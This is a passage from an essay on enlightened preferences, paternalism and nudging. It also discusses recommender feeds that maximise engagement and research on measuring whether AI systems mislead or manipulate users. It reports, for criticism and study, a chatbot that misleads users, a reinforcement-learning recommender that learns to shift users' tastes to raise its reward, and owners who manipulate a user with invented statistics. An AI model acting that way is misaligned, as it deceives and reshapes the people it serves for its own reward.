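The experiment also excluded the people most attached to Facebook, because they wanted too much money to leave it. Each participant left while her friends stayed, so the results don't show how she would value a world in which nobody used the site.

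### Tarsney's three-way comparison

Tarsney proposes judging particular AI systems by comparing people's beliefs or choices before they see a system's output, after they see it, and under conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage.

Suppose researchers test a chatbot that helps people choose between two savings accounts. Before talking to the chatbot, 50 per cent choose the account without a fee, and afterwards 35 per cent do. After reading the terms, comparing reviews and thinking for a week, 80 per cent endorse choosing the account without a fee. The chatbot has widened the gap between the share who choose this account and the share who endorse it from 30 percentage points to 45, so it is misleading. If it had raised the share who choose the account to 70 per cent, the gap would have narrowed to 10 points.

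These averages can hide changes in individual people. If the chatbot moved 20 people towards the account each would endorse and 20 others away from it, the overall shares might not change. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same people through all three stages. But then everyone would reflect after talking to the chatbot, and its influence may carry over into what they endorse. This is probably a minor problem with savings accounts, but it could ruin the test for a feed that has changed what Ana enjoys.

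Researchers could check whether the chatbot still affects people's choices after they reflect by having a second group reflect without ever using it. If they assign people to the groups at random and the chatbot has no lasting effect, both groups should endorse much the same choices on average. A clear difference would show that the chatbot had an effect that information and time didn't remove.

Tarsney admits that his comparison takes far too much human work for routine use, since evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours. For example, testing 50 choices with 100 people each, at two hours a person, would take 10,000 hours. Companies can cheaply adapt a model for a marketing campaign or an election, and each adapted version might mislead people in its own way.

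He therefore suggests training a defensive AI system that detects misleading statements and adds useful context to them. Its developers would reward it for moving people towards the conclusions that others had reached through long inquiry. They could collect those conclusions once per generation of AI, instead of once for every model they wanted to check.

### Predicting reflection by machine

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt at such prediction. As Tarsney explains, it combined a small number of slow, careful judgements with a larger number of quick ones, on tasks that included checking political claims. For instance, researchers might ask a thousand people for their first impression of a claim about crime figures and pay thirty of them to research it for an hour. A machine learning model then learns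 how the thirty people's first impressions relate to their researched judgements, and predicts what the other 970 would have concluded.

This works only if the relation also holds for the people who did no research. It could fail if the thirty people who did were unusually patient, or if the model was trained on claims about crime but had to predict judgements about vaccines.

A user could also ask an AI system whether she would change her mind after researching a topic for a day. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed such questions in *Truthful AI* (2021) as a way for a system that avoids falsehoods to give users more protection. Tarsney considers the idea useful but insufficient, because people often have no chance to question an advertisement, and a capable system might win so much trust that they never think to ask.

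Large language models have since made it easier to imitate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced their answers to a long social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained much weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, where the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers averaged only about 0.2 across 19 studies.

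Both projects tried to predict people's ordinary answers. To test predictions of considered answers, researchers need data from people who have deliberated. America in One Room would be a good source, because 523 people completed the weekend and rated 47 proposals before and after it, giving up to 24,581 pairs of answers. Researchers could show a machine the first answer in each pair and ask it to predict the second. They should score it on the answers that changed, because a machine that always predicted no change might seem accurate without having learned anything about reflection.

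Automating the discussion instead of the judgement can also reduce the cost. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, ask whether technology could spread some of the benefits of organised deliberation beyond small samples. People would still form their own judgements, so nobody would have to trust a prediction of them.

### Missing facts and changed values

Most of these methods detect missing facts better than they detect changes in what people value.

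| Method | What we have to assume | Can it detect missing facts? | Can it detect changed tastes or values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical simulation | Uninformed people would come to agree with informed people of the same background | Yes, if they would | No |
| Deliberative poll | Balanced discussion brings people closer to their considered views | Yes | Rarely, since everyone starts from the tastes she already has |
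| A month without the product | A change of mind comes from learning, not just from a weaker habit | Only about what the alternative is like | Yes, if they fade without exposure |
| Three-way comparison | The influence doesn't distort people's reflection | Yes | Only if another group reflects without exposure |
| Machine prediction | Quick and considered judgements are related in the same way for everyone | Yes, if the people it learned from had the facts | Only if it learned from both exposed and unexposed people |

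To detect a change in someone's values, researchers need similar people whom the influence didn't reach, as Lukes had with the two steel towns in Indiana. Random assignment gives a much better comparison than two towns.

### A study of Ana's feed

Suppose researchers recruit 1,600 people who install the app in January and mostly watch cooking videos. The researchers randomly assign half to the usual feed, which ranks clips by expected watch time, and half to a neutral feed, which shows the newest videos from the channels they follow. In July, half of each group spends two weeks reflecting. They look through their own viewing logs and sleep records, read fact-checks of what they watched, learn how their feed chose it, and discuss all this in small groups that include users of both feeds. They also try the other feed for a few evenings, so that nobody rejects it just because it is unfamiliar.

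Everyone then chooses which feed to have for the next six months, and the researchers provide it. These are invented results for the share who choose the neutral feed:

| Feed since January | Without reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 75% |
| Ranked by watch time | 30% | 50% |

Without reflection, the two groups differ by 40 points. Reflection reduces the gap to 25, so about 15 points came from missing facts and hasty judgement. With 400 people in each cell, the margin of error on the remaining gap is about 6 or 7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The groups had the same tastes on average in January, and by July they have the same kinds of information, so the feeds must have caused the remaining gap.

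The researchers could then ask everyone to stop using the app for a month and choose again. If the gap fell to 15 points, about 10 points of it would have depended on a habit that fades. The remaining 15 points would be the best evidence that the ranked feed had made a more lasting change to people's tastes or values.

This still wouldn't show which group chooses better. The researchers could show both reflective groups how the ranked feed had tested clips on its viewers, and ask whether they would have agreed to that. The answers from people with the neutral feed matter most, because they are the closest available substitute for the unaffected Ana. If most of them would have refused and they still prefer their own feed, there is a strong case that the ranked feed harms people like Ana.

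A finding about Ana herself would be less certain. If she took part, we would know what she chose after reflecting, but we would have to infer what she would have chosen after six months with the neutral feed. If 80 per cent of the people who most resembled her in January, and who then got the neutral feed, preferred to keep it, she would probably have done the same, though she might have been among the other 20 per cent.

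At 15 hours a person, the 800 people who reflect would spend 12,000 hours on the fortnight. The researchers would need the company's cooperation or their own version of the app, and they would have to keep track of everyone who deleted it. If the people who disliked the ranked feed deleted the app in March, those left in July would be the ones who enjoyed it, and the researchers would greatly overestimate how many people had come to like the feed.

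## The paternalism objection

In July, Ana says she likes her evenings. A judge who goes by her enlightened preferences, rather than her choices and answers, may still tell her that the feed harmed her. Many people will call this paternalistic, which could mean several things. Ana may resent a stranger contradicting her about her own life. She may also fear being coerced, since anyone who claims to know what she would want on reflection can use that claim to justify making her do it. And a company could use the same argument to excuse manipulating her towards whatever it thinks she would want on reflection, by claiming that this did her no harm.

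### Contradicting a contented person

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) grants this about feelings but not about circumstances, because self-deception, overconfidence and ignorance often stop people from doing what is good for them. Ana knows how it feels to watch the clips, but the company knows much more about how it chose them. A judge can tell her that she would have preferred to spend her evenings differently if she had known how the clips were chosen, and still accept that she enjoys her evenings as they are.

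People accept this sort of correction from friends, and they make it themselves when they look back on a job or a love affair they were happy in at the time. It is harder to accept when Ana has seen all the facts and still approves. A judge might then find harm only because Ana, in January, would have refused the process that changed her. He would be telling a well-informed adult that her considered opinion doesn't count because of how she came to hold it, and most people's convictions could be dismissed for the same reason.

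The judge can soften the objection by reporting what he found. If he says that most people like Ana would have refused the process, and that those who had a neutral feed prefer to keep it, she can check both claims and still answer that she is glad anyway. But if he also says that the feed harmed her, he is overruling her, and a defender of the standard should admit it.

### Berlin and the real self

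In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) distinguished negative freedom, which is roughly how many options are open to a person, from positive freedom, which is being master of one's own life. He thought that rulers had often used the idea of positive freedom to excuse oppression. The reasoning begins harmlessly, with a person who wants to be governed by her reason and not by her cravings. This divides her into a higher self and a lower one. Somebody else then says he knows what her higher self wants, perhaps claiming to speak for reason, her class or her nation. He forces her to do it, but denies that he is forcing her because her "real" self has supposedly willed it.

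Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he thought it monstrous to go further and equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. An official who bans Ana's app does this if he says that Ana has really chosen the ban because Ana-Plus would have. He avoids it if he says that he is overriding what Ana wants because he thinks she will be better off. That makes clear that he is coercing her, so she can argue about whether he should.

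Treating enlightened preferences as evidence of what is good for Ana therefore answers part of Berlin's charge, because nobody has to claim that the evidence is her will. It doesn't answer the part about power, because an official who alone can run the procedure can find in Ana's higher self whatever he hopes to find. Lukes's concept of real interests is open to the same abuse, and Tarsney preferred a subjective standard partly to prevent such abuse.

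The idea of a real self is tempting partly because people sometimes choose badly. Hausman (2018) admits that a wise, well-informed older sibling who sought his good could make better decisions for him than he does. Railton's advisor fits this description. Ana might reasonably let such a person make some decisions for her, but those who offer to do so will be officials and companies, who know much less about her and have other concerns besides her good.

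### The manipulator's excuse

Suppose the app's owners decide that Ana would, on reflection, rather be asleep by eleven. They send her invented statistics about women her age who lost their jobs because they were tired, and she starts going to bed on time. If the owners are right about her, the messages benefit her according to the harm formula. The messages also aren't manipulative by Tarsney's definition, since they move her towards what she would endorse. The owners can say they only helped Ana live as she would want to.

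Even if the owners did Ana no harm, they may still have wronged her, as with the son who pretended to be his dead father to get his mother to hospital. They have also asked her reflective self too narrow a question. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) distinguishes being glad that one made a choice from being glad that somebody steered one into making it. A woman who wants to make her own choices, including her own mistakes, may be glad of the early nights and still object to how she got them. If she objects strongly enough, her enlightened preferences will rank the early nights, together with the steering, below the late nights.

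The excuse also depends on the owners judging correctly what users would endorse. Suppose an early night benefits a user by 2 if she would endorse it and harms her by 4 if she wouldn't, perhaps because the late clips are the only company she has. The messages then do good on average only if the owners are right more than two thirds of the time. Mill thought that when the public interferes in someone's private life, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place." He was thinking of majorities and governments, but a company with something to sell probably judges no better.

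An honest message would avoid most of this risk. The owners could tell Ana how late she has been watching and how little she has slept, and if they had misjudged her, she could ignore them. If she would endorse going to bed once she was informed, informing her should work fairly often. Manipulation gains the most where information fails, as it did for the mother with dementia. The excuse is therefore strongest when nobody can reason with the person, and it hardly applies to a company that could send Ana an accurate message the next morning.

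### Judging harm without interfering

Defenders of the standard often reply that judging harm is one thing and interfering is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when three conditions hold:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does it without Y's consent.
- X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

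A researcher who writes in her notebook that the feed harmed Ana hasn't interfered with anything, so by this analysis she isn't a paternalist. People also recognise many harms that nobody may forcibly prevent, such as those of a bad marriage between adults.

The reply works as long as the person who makes the finding has no power to act on it and nobody else is obliged to. It fails if a law requires a regulator to remove any product that harms its users, because a finding of harm then means the app must be removed. It also fails if the judge already controls Ana's options. If a designer programs a system to maximise its estimate of her enlightened preferences, each new estimate changes what she sees, so he has no separate stage at which to ask whether he may interfere.

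Even a published finding with no legal force can harm Ana. If a newspaper reports that viewers of political clips hold opinions that an algorithm gave them, her colleagues have an excuse to stop listening to her. She may lose standing in arguments about rents, even if her opinion on rents is sound. The researcher can reduce this damage by saying only that the feed made people's evenings worse, but the newspaper may still draw conclusions about their politics.

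If somebody does intend to act, it matters how far the action goes. Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. For Ana, soft paternalism might mean a screen that interrupts the clips once, explains how the app picks them, and asks whether she wants to continue, and it would have to let her if she said yes.

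Philosophers also distinguish interfering with someone's means from interfering with her ends. A weak paternalist would make a motorist wear a seat belt if she really prefers safety to convenience, while a strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she really prefers the wind in her hair to safety. Acting on someone's enlightened preferences can be either kind of paternalism. If Ana watches to stay informed and the clips are false, correcting her serves an end she already has. But if reflection would give her new ends, acting on those overrides the ones she has now, even if she would later approve.

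### Restraining the company and restraining Ana

A rule that forbids the company to test clips on its users still lets Ana watch as many as she likes, unlike a rule that locks her account after forty minutes. The first rule seems much easier to defend, because it restrains the party doing the manipulating.

Restricting a company can still be paternalistic. If the state stops a factory from making cigarettes, it restrains the manufacturer to protect the smoker. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this impure paternalism, because the people restrained aren't only the people protected. It differs from stopping a factory from polluting the air, because smokers consent to the risk, assuming the relevant information is available to them. In July Ana likes her feed, and a ban on ranking clips by watch time would take it away from her.

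Whether Ana consented therefore matters. The company kept its ranking formula private and never asked her whether it could experiment on her tastes, so in that respect she is more like someone breathing polluted air than a smoker who has read the packet. If the company had explained everything in January and she had agreed, a ban would be straightforwardly paternalistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses the case for a right not to be manipulated in *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). If the law left enforcement to the target, such a right would restrain the company without overruling Ana, because she could decide whether to complain, but the drawback is that contented people rarely do.

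There is a similar difference between stopping an influence and adding another one to undo it. To stop the ranking, a judge has to know that it is bad for people like Ana. To design a feed that gradually leads her back to cooking, he also has to know where she ought to end up and how hard to push. Wrongly pushing her towards cooking would also be worse than wrongly stopping the ranking. She could still search for the clips herself if the ranking stopped, but the push would instil a second set of tastes on top of the first and make it even harder to find out what she would have wanted without either influence.

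Stopping the influence isn't always enough, because a habit can outlast its cause. If the clips have taught Ana to distrust every newspaper, she will still distrust them after the clips stop. A counter-influence is easier to justify if she chooses it. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, suggest that people use nudging techniques on themselves. Ana could move the app to the last screen of her phone, or leave the phone in the kitchen at ten. Many countries don't let people take the stronger step of making a legally binding agreement with their future selves, for example by banning themselves from casinos. Self-nudging lets Ana choose the direction, which answers Berlin's objection, but in July she sees nothing to correct, so she has no reason to try it.

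### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about most of these questions in connection with nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed that governments and employers arrange people's options to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", without removing any. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard is close to a definition of enlightened preferences.

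Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that this is paternalism, though of means rather than ends. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her pick the destination. The test is easy to apply to Edna, a professor who has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is very glad when the university enrols her automatically. It also works for Ted, who wishes he could stop smoking and finally quits when the government requires graphic pictures on cigarette packets.

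Mary's case is more difficult. She prefers whichever health plan is the default, whether it is cheap with limited coverage or expensive with generous coverage. She would judge herself better off either way, so the test doesn't settle which default to choose. Sunstein would then inquire into her welfare directly, or look at what informed people select when they have to choose for themselves. He points out that the test still rules out any plan Mary would end up disliking.

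Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, thinks the test covers much less than this. He accepts it for people who know that they lack self-control, but doubts that many people would say they do. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue with self-control. That counts against Sugden's guess, although people can admit to such an issue without wanting the government to intervene. Sunstein also cites surveys in which strong majorities in several countries approve of nudges towards healthy living, and concedes that approving of a nudge in general differs from wanting it for oneself.

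Sugden's deeper objection is that people like Mary have no hidden preference that a nudge could serve. In a reply quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he adds that Sunstein is wrong to think of nudges as causing changes in preference. He discusses Thomas, a patient who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he stands to lose without it, but who would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he stood to lose by having it. If the doctor only directed Thomas's attention, his later satisfaction may show little more than which possible losses he is still focusing on.

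In *Escaping Paternalism* (2019), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners can't get the knowledge they would need. For example, a worker may give too little thought to old age but also be unreasonably afraid of poverty. If the two errors cancel out, she saves about the right amount, and a nudge that corrects only the first will make her save too much. The planner would have to know both errors, their size, and what she already does to control them, and would need the same knowledge about everyone else who gets the nudge. *The Paternal State and the Police State*, published in Law & Liberty, complains that behavioural economists find individuals less than rational but apparently exempt policy-makers.

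Till Grüne-Yanoff attacks the theory of welfare behind the test. In *Old wine in new casks*, he argues that nudges limit freedom, and that Thaler and Sunstein justify the loss by a gain in welfare. That justification depends on what they mean by welfare, and he finds that their notions of it respect neither the subjectivity nor the plurality of people's values. If they take a person's welfare to be the satisfaction of corrected preferences, somebody has to choose the corrections, and the person may not share the values behind them. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* reaches the related conclusion that theories of laundered preferences can't account for concerns about autonomy, since a person may get exactly what she would have wanted on reflection and still mind that she had no say in it.

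Pettigrew gives an example of how the choice of corrections can bring in values. An employee pays £140 a month into her pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. She cares much less about herself at seventy than about herself now. Her corrected self would welcome the nudge if this is a mistake in reasoning, but not if it is just how she weighs her life. Experts disagree about which it is. Pettigrew concludes that the nudger should nearly always use the employee's own conception of rationality, unless she holds it only because of misleading evidence. This keeps other people's theories of rationality from being imposed on her, but many well-meant nudges then fail the test.

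### Respect for choices and respect for preferences

A critic who rejects nudges still has to say what in Ana deserves respect. Sugden answers that it is her choices, whether or not they fit coherent preferences. He thinks most people more naturally identify with the self that acts, buys and sells than with the self that makes plans. Grill replies in *Respect for what?* that something must do the identifying, and that only a self that reflects on its life could declare itself to be its acting self.

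Grill argues that choices and preferences separately deserve respect. Suppose a vegetarian absent-mindedly picks up a beef wrap in a cafeteria. A colleague has good reason to stop him, but it would be somewhat disrespectful simply to replace the wrap on his tray with a hummus one. Now suppose a hiker who loves fashionable jackets has brought no outdoor clothes. She makes no choice, because she assumes that her hosts will decide which jacket to lend her. Grill thinks they still have some reason to lend her the fashionable one, although the windproof one would be better for her.

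He adds that a person's "true" preferences deserve more respect than her others, but he defines them cautiously, as a subset of the preferences she already has. To find them, we remove any preference the world can't satisfy, and when two preferences conflict, we remove the weaker. If Ana would pay £3 for an evening of clips and £5 to be properly rested, and she can't have both, we remove her preference for the clips. We also remove her wish to learn about the election from inaccurate clips, because they can't satisfy it. This method doesn't require anyone to imagine what Ana would want with perfect knowledge, so an official has less room to invent preferences for her.

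This is a good answer to Berlin's worry about impersonation, though it still supports some interference that many people would reject. Grill discusses an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. If the patient's refusal rests on a hope of living forever in a paradise on Earth, and that hope can't come true, the doctors have some reason to give the transfusion even against the patient's explicit choice. But Grill thinks the choice itself is a reason not to give it.

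Grill's account also provides no way to identify a taste that an outside influence has instilled. If the feed makes Ana want the clips so much that she would pay £6, the account discards her wish for rest. Grill says he is dealing with ordinary cases, not manipulation, so this isn't a failure by his own standard. But a theory cautious enough to satisfy the anti-paternalist may offer no guidance about the people whose preferences others have changed most.

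### Nudges that change the judge

The test in *Nudge* relies on people's judgement afterwards, when the nudge may already have changed the values they judge by. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised this problem in a 2019 manuscript, and they return to it in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025). They focus on transformative experiences, such as having a child, which can change what a person cares about. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so their judgement doesn't settle which choice was better for them.

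Pettigrew's example is a man who prefers to remain child-free but would love being a parent if he adopted. The government nudges him to adopt, and he bonds with the child and is delighted that he was nudged. The nudge is therefore acceptable if only his later view counts. Yet the government pushed him towards an end he didn't have, knowing that he would come to have it as a result. Requiring his approval beforehand as well seems to solve the problem, because he would have said no.

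But Pettigrew shows that asking twice can also go wrong. Someone might value a child-free life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If she adopts a child, those values fall to 8 and 12. She would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes both times, even though it leads her to a life she will value at only 12.

He therefore applies the weighted average from *Choosing for Changing Selves* to nudges. Each self scores a whole life, and the person's present self decides how much weight each score gets. If this woman gives her present self a weight of three quarters, life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. If she stays child-free, her values don't change, and that life scores 120. The nudge fails. The man who would love being a parent scores the two lives like this:

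| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |

With the same weights, life as a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for him, against 12 for staying child-free. Pettigrew also requires the nudge to be justified by the weights the man would use afterwards. If he would then favour his new self, the nudge meets this requirement too, and the government may nudge him after all.

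The result depends heavily on the figure of 128. If the later self has a weight of w, life as a parent ranks higher whenever 8 + 120w is more than 12, so w only has to be more than one thirtieth. An influence that makes people intensely satisfied could pass in the same way, even if they give their future selves almost no weight. This would be alarming for a content feed, though it is tolerable for parenthood, which most people think worth loving.

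Pettigrew says a nudger may not decide how much weight people should give their future selves when they haven't decided this themselves. The nudger would need strong evidence that, if they thought about it, they would set weights that favour the nudge both before and after it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which Pettigrew thinks is wrong for the same reason as party propaganda in schools. He says the point may extend to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. The company didn't ask Ana how much weight she gives a future self who loves angry clips, and she has probably never considered it.

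### Who shaped the choices last

Lichtenberg retells a story by the lawyer William Simon that makes the anti-paternalist's usual alternative, leaving people's choices alone, look less neutral. Simon was defending Mrs Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident, who had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. He wanted the decision to be hers, so he listed the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and finished by saying that it wouldn't be total justice. She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went through the same considerations with her, but put the disadvantages of a trial last and left out the remark about justice, and she accepted the deal.

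Neither lawyer lied to Mrs Jones or threatened her, and if we defer to what she chose, we side with whichever of them spoke to her last. Deferring to Ana's choices in July likewise means siding with the company, which has been adjusting what she sees every night for six months. Relying on what Ana says has the same problem, because the company has had the same chance to shape that. An objective list of goods gives the power to whoever writes the list.

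Nudging is also commonly defended on the ground that no arrangement is neutral, a point Sunstein extends to customs and even the weather in an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*. This defence proves less than it seems to, because, as *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* points out, people's surroundings shape their ends as well as their means. If the fact that something will shape people's choices entitles a government to steer their means, it should equally entitle the government to steer their ends. Most defenders of nudges don't want that, so they can't use this fact to justify steering means.

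An anti-paternalist can accept that companies shape what people want and still think the state is more dangerous. Ana can delete an app, but a government can fine her or lock her up, and it may keep using a power long after the reasons for granting it are gone. This is a strong argument against restricting Ana based on a disputed estimate of what she would want, but a much weaker one for letting the company keep experimenting on her without asking. Her freedom to delete the app protects her only as long as she is still able to want to delete it.

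## Recommender systems that optimise engagement

Each time Ana opens the app, it has to choose a few clips out of millions. According to Brown, large platforms usually remove posts that break the rules, narrow the rest to about 500 that might interest the user, score each one, and then adjust the order so that, for instance, one creator doesn't fill the whole screen. The scores come mostly from predictions of what the user will do. In a simplified formula that Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the probability of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, while expected viewing time has a weight of 4. Posts lose points if they are probably clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account.

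Suppose a recommender scores each clip by adding the chance of a like, 3 times the chance of a comment, 10 times the chance of a share and 4 times the predicted viewing time in minutes. There is a 20 per cent chance that Ana will like a clip about bread, a 2 per cent chance that she will comment on it and a 1 per cent chance that she will share it, and she will probably watch for half a minute. The clip scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.36. For a clip of a furious row in the city council, the chances are 10, 10 and 5 per cent, and she will probably watch for 0.6 minutes. It scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.3, so Ana sees the row first. The formula leaves out what she would want on reflection and how the clips might change her tastes.

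### How ranking can change a person

A system like this can change Ana in small steps that each look harmless:

1. The app shows her cooking videos and a few other clips, partly to find out what else she will watch.
2. One evening she watches the council row to the end, so the system predicts that she will watch similar clips and shows her more of them.
3. The clips affect her slightly. She learns who the politicians are, picks a side, and starts to find recipes slow.
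4. She now watches political clips for longer, and the system bases its next predictions on this new behaviour.

After some months, engineers can't tell from her log whether the system discovered an interest she already had, she changed on her own, or the system taught her to behave in ways that raise its score. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that this uncertainty affects any recommender that keeps learning from its users.

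The system in these steps is trained only to predict what Ana will watch tonight. Some companies instead train recommenders by reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward over time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that this gives a system an incentive to change people's tastes. Some tastes bring more reward than others, because there is more content to satisfy them or because people with strong tastes watch more than people with mild ones.

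For example, suppose Ana would always watch cooking videos for 20 minutes a night, but would watch political clips for 15 minutes a night in the first month and 120 minutes a night after that. A system that maximises tonight's viewing shows her cooking videos. Over 180 nights, however, she would watch 3,600 minutes of cooking videos or 18,450 minutes of political clips. A system that maximises the six-month total will therefore show her political clips from the start, even though she watches less in the first month. As with Bob and the conspiracy videos, this can happen without anyone intending it.

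### Serving an impulse

A feed can also keep Ana watching longer than she wants without changing what she wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, although she was hoping he would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each clip, the impulsive self may carry on to the next one before the reflective self has a say. The model has four quantities:

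- v is the average value of a clip to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could do with the time instead.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that a clip makes her watch the next one on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

On average, then:

Clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

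Value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first fraction in each line covers the clips she watches until she has had enough. The second covers those she then watches on impulse, each of which leaves her worse off by W. Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Clips watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
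| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only how many clips she watches can't tell the second row from the third. In the last row, each visit would leave her 4 points worse off, so she stays away. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform changes nothing but moreishness, the level that maximises viewing makes a visit worth exactly nothing to the user. They assume that the company wants only to make people happy but mistakenly treats what people do as what they want.

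If moreish content is also more enjoyable, a little more of it can leave a user better off, until the extra time on the app outweighs the extra enjoyment.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the reflective self's existing preferences as the benchmark. They treat these as the person's actual preferences and assume that past viewing doesn't change them. Suppose instead that v changes, so that Ana would have valued a political clip at 0.8 in January but values it at 1.5 by July. With q at 0.9 and p at 0.8, the value of a visit is −6 by her January preferences and 1 by her July ones. The model is a good guide to whether a feed exploits Ana's impulses, but it gives no basis for choosing between these two figures.

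Users also react differently to the two problems. People whose impulses a feed exploits tend to regret the time they spend on it and may welcome limits like those Allcott and colleagues offered, while people whose preferences have changed may do neither.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and, for each tweet, reported their feelings and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

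The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and reading them made people feel worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, users' revealed preferences favoured the ranking, but their stated preferences went against it.

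The researchers also ranked the tweets by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter picked, but they were less partisan almost entirely because tweets from the other side had dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been hardly any civil tweets from opponents among the twenty, so a platform with millions to choose from might get a better result.

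This is good evidence that engagement ranking can differ from what people say they want, but much weaker evidence about their enlightened preferences. Participants gave their answers just after reading each tweet, without fact-checks or time to reflect. With more information, some might have wanted to hear more from their opponents, and others might have decided that an infuriating tweet about a real injustice was worth reading. They had also been using Twitter for some time, so the site may already have influenced their answers. It may have influenced the comparison too, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

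### Whether feeds change what people want

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after each tweet, and such feelings may not last. Guess and colleagues (2023) looked for longer effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* by moving some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. They found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other political side over periods of up to three months. A companion experiment on reshared posts also detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

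Studies of YouTube also give some reason to doubt that its recommendations lead viewers step by step to extreme videos, as many people had suspected they did. The studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Some of these viewers were presumably looking for such videos already.

Other experiments did find changes, though most were smaller or more temporary than Ana's. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues found that the rating a system predicts for an item shifts people's own ratings towards it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds altered the emotions they expressed in their posts. But ratings are only stated preferences, and the emotional changes may not have lasted.

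The null results count against the idea that ranking quickly makes people hate their opponents. They are less relevant to Ana, because they concern political attitudes, and she might come to love angry clips without changing her opinion of anyone. Most participants had also used these sites for years, so three months without ranking may be too short to undo its effects. And if ranking encourages everyone to write angrier posts, people who switch to a chronological feed will still see them.

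Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders change preferences in undesirable ways, and the experiments described here don't measure it either. There is fairly good evidence that feeds exploit impulses, but little that they change lasting tastes. Ana's story could happen, but we don't know how common it is.

### Penalising unnatural changes

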